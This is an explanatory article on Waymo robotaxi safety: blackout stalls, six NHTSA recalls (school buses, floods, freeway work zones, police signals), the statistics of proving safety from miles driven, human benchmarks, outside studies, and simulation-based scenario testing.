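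Fortune (2025) described some cars stopping in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled for two minutes or longer. That count may include some cars more than once, since Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city at hundreds of cars.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the stalled cars also hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator only that this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

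City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely, but they told the city this does not always work. By Waymo's count, its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more. The company eventually suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

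In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a "floor", or minimum standard. He had already questioned what Waymo's cars do while they wait for an answer. He considers them Level 4 if they keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, as opposed to simply pausing. A floor could require the car to leave the junction before it stops, but the car would then need enough confidence in its perception to move. The Cruise car had that confidence without good reason.

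Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The company says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

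A California law passed in 2024 gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. A firefighter could use the line to report that a car is blocking a street, but someone would still have to be able to move the car.

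## Why do robotaxis enter closed lanes and flooded roads?

Waymo's cars have hit gates, passed school buses, and entered flood water and closed freeway lanes when they should have stopped. Waymo filed six safety recalls with NHTSA over such behaviour between May 2025 and November 2026. No cars had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can send every car new software or new limits on where it may drive. It sometimes did so months before it filed the recall.

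A car may enter a closed lane because its perception software misses the cones, or detects them without recognizing that they close the lane. The software may also identify the closure correctly, and the planner may still choose the lane because every alternative scores worse. More recordings of cones would help a car that misses them, but fixing the planner's choice requires engineers to change how it scores the lanes.

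Waymo's recall reports are short, and in four of them the company gave nothing under "Description of the cause". Readers have to infer which step failed from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy, which sometimes fit more than one explanation.

### Chains and flood water

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the car detected the barrier or to how it responded.

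A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. If a lidar sends out rows of pulses 0.1 degrees apart, the rows are 7 cm apart at a distance of 40 m. A chain 2 cm thick can hang between two rows and reflect almost none of the pulses. This recall is the most likely of the six to involve hazards that the car did not detect.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at a lower speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

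Slowing down helps much less with water than with many other objects a car is uncertain about. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the water's surface, so the depth may remain unknown however close the car gets. A car can also float at low speed. A watertight car weighing 2,200 kg, with a footprint of 9 m², floats once the water reaches about 25 cm above its underside, and a current can push it off the road before then.

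Waymo defines the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. This suggests that the perception system detected a hazard but the planner didn't respond strongly enough. The planner may have underestimated the probability of deep water, or given too much weight to the drawbacks of stopping, such as the risk of being hit from behind, which would be greater on a faster road. Waymo does not say which.

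On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood, according to its own report. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* instead calls the remedy a software update. Waymo's restrictions would not help a car that still reached deep water, and the company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions had probably missed some places.

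### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists by date the 13 entries into freeway construction zones that preceded the June 2026 recall. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the software missed them, or that it detected them but did not connect them with the ramp.

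Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed neighbouring lane. Waymo says they did so because they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

Traffic cones mark a lane as closed, but the gaps between them may be wide enough for a car, so a planner that checks only for collisions may find a path through.

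The two causes can also be hard to tell apart from outside the car, because they can produce the same behavior. Suppose staying in lane has an expected penalty of 100, because the vehicle ahead may brake suddenly, and entering a construction zone has a penalty of 500. If the software is certain the zone is there, the car stays in its lane. If the software gives the zone a probability of only 10%, the expected penalty for entering is 50, and the car drives between the cones. The car would also drive between the cones if the software were certain about the zone but engineers had set the penalty for entering at 50 instead of 500.

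Elliot Slade, a passenger on one construction-zone ride in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights. Either cause could explain the behavior he described.

Waymo's new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when the car may already be inside a zone, which limits the danger if the other changes fail. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. It also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone.

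### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, for example, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and along its whole left side.

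The school-bus recall is the clearest case in which the software identified a hazard but the planner gave more weight to another concern. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars have features to stop them from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The planner then moved the car forward while the bus was still displaying its stop signals.

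These features caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software concluded more often that the car was impeding a bus, which triggered a previously harmless rule. A test of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this, because the fault came from how two parts of the system worked together.

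Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority, and installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures.

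The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that, according to the district, violations continued after software updates, with five in November and one on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have involved cars without the final version of the software, but the one on 1 December cannot have. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

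Waymo cars were still driving in Austin during those hours on 12 January 2026, when one passed a school bus at 7:55 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without crashing.

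In this account, the car had stopped correctly, but the person who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty misread the scene. The rule about impeding other vehicles played no part, and the November update could not have prevented the person's mistake. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the same bus, so doing better than human drivers is not a demanding standard here.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

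On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA says most of the school bus incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software fix. It refers to "a large number" of incidents, but the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

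The later incidents show that the fix missed some of the ways a car can end up passing a stopped bus. The fix may still have made such incidents less frequent per mile, because the cars have driven much further since the fix than they did between the faulty release and the fix. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and the fleet has grown since then.

Suppose the cars passed 20 stopped buses in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, while driving two million miles a week, and 30 more in the following 36 school weeks, while driving three million miles a week. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate fell by three-quarters, from 1.1 to 0.28 per million miles. If the rate had stayed the same, about 86% would have come after the fix. Both shares are "a majority", so that description doesn't show whether the rate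 fell.

Even a rate per mile would be imperfect, since the cars meet school buses only at certain times and places. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car passed it illegally. Changes in reporting could distort that too, because school districts had more reason to search their bus-camera footage for Waymo cars after the first news reports.

According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and an incident does not always lead to a citation. Waymo discovered the first incident listed in its 2025 recall report through its own monitoring, without a citation.

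### US 101 and Interstate 280

The freeway problem also returned after a fix. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back all the traffic behind them (a traffic break). According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

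The published accounts do not identify which step failed on Interstate 280. The perception software may well have detected the patrol cars as slow vehicles, which a car would normally overtake. A traffic break has no physical markers, so the car has to infer the closure from how the police are driving.

The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites Waymo's NHTSA filings, suggests that the November incidents, as a group, happened because the cars failed to recognize closures. It reports that eight cars between 1 October and 6 November did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo limited where its cars could drive to make them less likely to enter closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, and Waymo added further limits over the next two days.

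On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. A spokesperson said in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present. The DMV said these incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones in May.

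The DMV announced the order on 17 November, the same day that news of Waymo's nationwide freeway pause came out. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause probably began earlier, since Tiền Phong reports that interim limits covered the entire fleet by 11 November.

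Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was still safely providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets. It later said that none of the closed-lane events in the recall involved injuries or collisions. In its report on the 13 spring entries, Waymo mentions no collision either. But 24 entries are too few to show that the risk is small. If each entry had a 10% chance of a collision, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the 24 led to one.

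Differences in the amount of driving also complicate the comparison between spring and autumn. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. By autumn it had more cars and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. The rate per freeway mile may therefore have fallen, but both periods begin and end with an incident, so they cannot give a reliable rate.

The entries are also not independent. All the cars run much the same software, so one confusing closure can lead several of them to make the same mistake in a day, as happened with seven cars on 18 May. The 13 spring entries fell on three dates. Counting cars therefore overstates how many different situations the software gets wrong, but a single fault can still quickly put many cars in front of the same road crew.

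The DMV's decision does not depend on whether the rate rose or fell. Workers on foot in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out, and a car that enters at speed endangers them even if such entries have become rarer.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall in November, about police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, at a junction on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

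The software had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. According to Tiền Phong, it did not reliably retain the instruction while the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe also lost information it had gathered.

One fix is for the car to treat a stop signal as valid until the officer gives a new one. The software would also need a way to decide when the signal has lapsed, perhaps by asking a remote worker. Otherwise, the car would wait indefinitely if the officer left while hidden behind a lorry.

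Waymo linked only this collision to the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Repairing the software or restricting the car

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Software repair | Limits on where cars drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
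| Gates and chains | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Complete by 26 December 2024 | None reported |
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 5–17 November 2025 | None reported |
| Flooded roads | 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | In development when filed | From 20 April 2026 |
| Freeway work zones | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | 16–29 June 2026 | Freeway limits, eased from 25 June |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | In development when filed | From 6 November, tightened by 11 November |
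| Officers directing traffic | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | None reported |

The vehicle counts show how many cars had the affected software, not how many misbehaved. They rise mainly because the fleet grew.

Other sources give different dates for some of these recalls. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* dates the flood recall to 30 April. NHTSA dates Waymo's report on it to 1 May, and the published copy is dated 6 May. NHTSA dates the June report to 12 June, but the first published copy is from 17 June, and Waymo amended it on 2 July to describe the finished remedy. Waymo announced the two November recalls on 20 November, a day after filing them. Rivers's article, dated 30 November, covers the same two recalls.

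Restricting where the cars drive is faster than repairing their software. Waymo limited driving near possible floods on the day of the San Antonio incident, before it had a software repair. But a partial restriction works only if the company knows where the danger is. It can mark a planned ramp closure on the map in advance, but it gets no warning of a police traffic break. The 6 November limits failed within three days, either because the company didn't know where the danger was or because the limits were too narrow.

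A complete freeway ban avoids that problem, but a month without freeway incidents during the ban isn't evidence that the software has improved, because no driverless cars are there to enter a closed lane. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for the cones. The DMV will consider lifting its order once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

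## What can road miles prove about rare crashes?

The recalls show that Waymo's cars make dangerous mistakes, but not how often the cars hurt people compared with human drivers. Researchers measure that by counting crashes over a known distance. The method works well for common crashes but badly for rare ones, such as fatal crashes, which are the rarest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

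(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*np*).

When *np* is 3, this comes to about 5%. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, a true rate above 3/*n* is hard to believe, because at that rate the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound and this shortcut the rule of three. A million miles without a death shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per million miles, about 275 times the American average.

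In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company must drive them 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

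Showing that the cars are slightly better than people takes much longer. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, a company would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving any improvement, which would take Waymo about half a century at its present pace. The death rate for human drivers may also change in the meantime, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

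A large improvement is easier to prove. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, an exact calculation gives an 87% chance of proving it after about 580 million miles. The formula behind the 11 billion figure doesn't work here because it assumes that deaths are numerous enough to follow a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock also give a simpler version, which would require only 78 million miles, but even with no deaths over that distance, the true rate could be as high as 3.8 per 100 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for the bell-curve assumption, but the 275 million figure does not depend on it.

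Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but it did most of that driving while already selling rides.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo publishes its mileage and crash counts for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. The comparison with human drivers includes crashes that were someone else's fault:

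| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |

The rate for any injury comes from about 180 crashes, enough for a fairly precise estimate, but the rate for serious injuries comes from very few. If 55 fewer crashes amount to a reduction of 94.8%, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three. The percentages for individual cities imply that one of Waymo's three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

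Three crashes could easily have been one or six by luck. An exact Poisson interval, the standard way to allow for this, assumes that crashes occur independently at a constant rate. If the true average over this distance were 8.8 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer, and if it were 0.6, a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85% to 99% below 58, so luck alone cannot plausibly explain the gap.

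Incomplete records are a bigger concern. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police recorded it as serious, and marks the crash "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time. If three of the unknown crashes later turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

Earlier editions of the data give some reason to watch for this. Waymo reported a 92% reduction with data to December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% with data to March. Each figure also implies about three serious crashes, so the count seems not to have grown over the last 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, the chance of no new serious crashes over that distance is about 17%. The flat count could be due to luck, better software or police reports that had not yet arrived.

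### Choosing a fair human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties it serves. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles, which is the figure to compare with a robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number would make them look about 1.8 times worse than they are.

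Waymo then adjusts for location. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their city average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If the fleet's own rate is 1.1, it is 75% below the adjusted benchmark, rather than 61% below the city average. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the public mileage data includes only annual averages.

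NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to account for this, but acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the benchmark drops from 3.77 to 2.56, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes only falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

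Waymo has changed its methods several times. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), in October 2024 it introduced the location adjustment and began counting injuries of unknown severity, the second of which makes its results look worse. In June 2025, it stopped displaying the comparison of all police-reported crashes on its website, though it kept those results in its downloadable files. Waymo argued that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which is a reasonable argument, but the company did choose which results to display.

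### What other researchers found

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with data from 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrians than human drivers. At the present benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so Waymo's cars probably had only two. The larger data set since then has greatly reduced the uncertainty.

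Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more evaluations from outside Waymo because much of the evidence comes from the company or its partners. The reinsurer Swiss Re, one of those partners, counted liability claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger of Swiss Re's two studies. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

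The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. For their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Most crashes were too minor to report. They found 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

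Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

Companies write the crash narratives, and judging them is subjective. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test. Among crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the model rated 46% as unreportable because the narrative never mentioned the police. The IIHS researchers may also have missed some crashes. If the true number were 96 instead of 64, Waymo's rate would still be 53% below the human rate.

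The study's method is independent, but its mileage figures and crash reports both come from Waymo. Companies must report crashes by law, but Cruise did not mention in its first reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Why San Francisco gives two answers

Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the difference lies in the type of crash, but the two human benchmarks also disagree. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes makes them comparable:

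| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | The same, Waymo's benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

The two teams worked separately, and their benchmarks match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urbanised area, which includes many quieter places, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on one adjustment. Even against the lower IIHS benchmark, with no allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about half the human rate.

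### Empty cars and drunk drivers

A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi often drives empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Jang studied crashes above a set level of severity across all operators. Someone was injured in 66% of the crashes with human drivers, 44% of those with an occupied driverless car, and 14% of those with an empty one. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes.

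Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Jang's figures support this reply. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied and had injury crashes at the same rate as the occupied ones, its injury crashes would have risen by a little over half, and the reduction would have shrunk from 82% to roughly 72%.

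Others object that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a company could beat it without matching a sober, attentive person. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace today's traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a service "safe".

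*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, who do similar work on the same streets. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles, but the comparison covered only about a million Waymo miles.

### Freeways, new software and rare faults

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Its cars have driven few freeway miles, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how they behave at 65 mph or around the closed freeway lanes they repeatedly entered. If a company drove 5 million freeway miles without a serious crash, the rule of three shows that its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 serious crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human benchmark for city streets.

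The total also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo argues that recent versions account for most of the miles, because its mileage has grown so fast. This is partly true, since Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and so drove 37% of the total in the first half of 2026. But a good record with earlier software is only indirect evidence about the current version. A single release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, after Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles.

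A new release cannot quickly build a record of its own. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or 8 million in two weeks. If no serious crash occurs in that time, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate is 3/8, or about 0.38 per million miles, which is still above the human rate of 0.21. Injury crashes are more informative because Waymo would normally expect about five in two weeks, or eleven if a faulty release doubled the rate. An alarm set at ten injury crashes would go off by mistake in only 5% of normal two-week periods, but it would miss the doubling more than a third of the time.

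Improvements are just as hard to confirm. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. There were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, so a change of that size could easily be chance. Waymo acknowledges that splitting its miles into smaller portions weakens the statistics, and it relies on separate checks to approve each release.

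Averages also hide rare faults. A new fault that caused one serious crash every 100 million miles would nearly double Waymo's rate of serious crashes, but the rate would still be 90% below the human benchmark. Many dangerous errors, such as driving past a stopped school bus, enter the statistics only if they cause a crash. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour contributed to them. It does this because police data also leaves out vehicles that weren't touched, but the exclusion could hide harm from robotaxis that stop in unexpected places.

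Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies widely by crash type. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the human benchmark. If one software fault caused several crashes, those crashes would not be independent, and the Poisson interval would be too narrow.

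### What other companies publish

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the remaining companies, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. Nobody can turn these counts into crash rates without mileage. Ten crashes would be a good record over 20 million miles but a terrible one over 200,000. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make companies report monthly mileage for each location as well.

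California collects some mileage data, so *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* could include Cruise. Over about 750,000 driverless miles, Cruise had a much higher crash rate than the human drivers in the study. Waymo's results therefore cannot be assumed to apply to other companies.

Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that companies report. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from all operators and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. The share of crashes in which a turning vehicle cut across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, between a fifth and just over half of the human share. But these shares don't measure how often driverless cars crash, because they would be the same if the cars had ten times as many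 crashes of every type.

The federal data can mislead even when used for this purpose. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" to find driverless crashes gets almost only Waymo's. Whether a car was towed is a poor sign of severity, because companies also tow cars that are barely damaged but can no longer drive themselves. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, but the $1,000 damage threshold does not apply if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. As a result, the rates for minor crashes are no longer comparable to any human benchmark.

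### What the record says about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a Level 4 car, from any company, in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in fatal crashes about 1.1 times over their 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance, so the lack of any proves very little.

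The larger total could prove more, but Waymo includes fatal crashes in the category "serious injury or worse" instead of listing them separately. It says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths. The category seems to contain three crashes, and the published summary does not show how many were fatal.

At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues measured, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal-crash involvements. A fleet with that rate would have about a 0.25% chance of having none, so if Waymo had none, that would be strong evidence that its cars are in fatal crashes less often than human drivers. If all three were fatal, we still couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars are safer, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would do at least that well 15% of the time. Fatal crashes that Waymo has not yet been able to classify would weaken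 the evidence further.

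## How are rare dangerous situations found and tested in simulation?

Situations that lead to severe crashes are rare on the road, so proving a car's safety by counting miles driven takes a long time. In a simulator, engineers can create these situations and repeat them thousands of times without endangering anyone. They describe each test as a scenario, a sequence of road situations and actions, such as a van dropping a box while another car approaches in the next lane.

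### Where scenarios come from

Many scenarios start as recordings from test cars and robotaxis. These show real traffic, but few contain a near miss. Crash records cover situations that hurt people, but most involve cars driven by people, and engineers usually have to fill in missing positions and speeds. Experts can add hazards that appear in neither source, such as a sensor failing halfway through a junction, but only if they think of them.

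*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a process that combines all of these. A program varies the parameters of each scenario, discards infeasible combinations, and ranks the rest by a risk score that includes the time left before a collision. For a car cutting in, the parameters are the gaps ahead and to the side, the difference in speed, and the timing. For a pedestrian, they include the crossing position, the walking speed, and how much of the person is hidden.

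A scenario with five parameters, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 versions. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), each simulated test of a commercial self-driving lorry's planner took about 47 seconds. At that speed, one computer would take about 54 days to run all 100,000 versions.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

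As with the guided tests of Apollo, a 30% failure rate in scenarios that engineers chose for their danger does not measure how often the car would crash in ordinary driving. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) separates falsification, the search for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure. Engineers need the individual failures to repair the software and the probability to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

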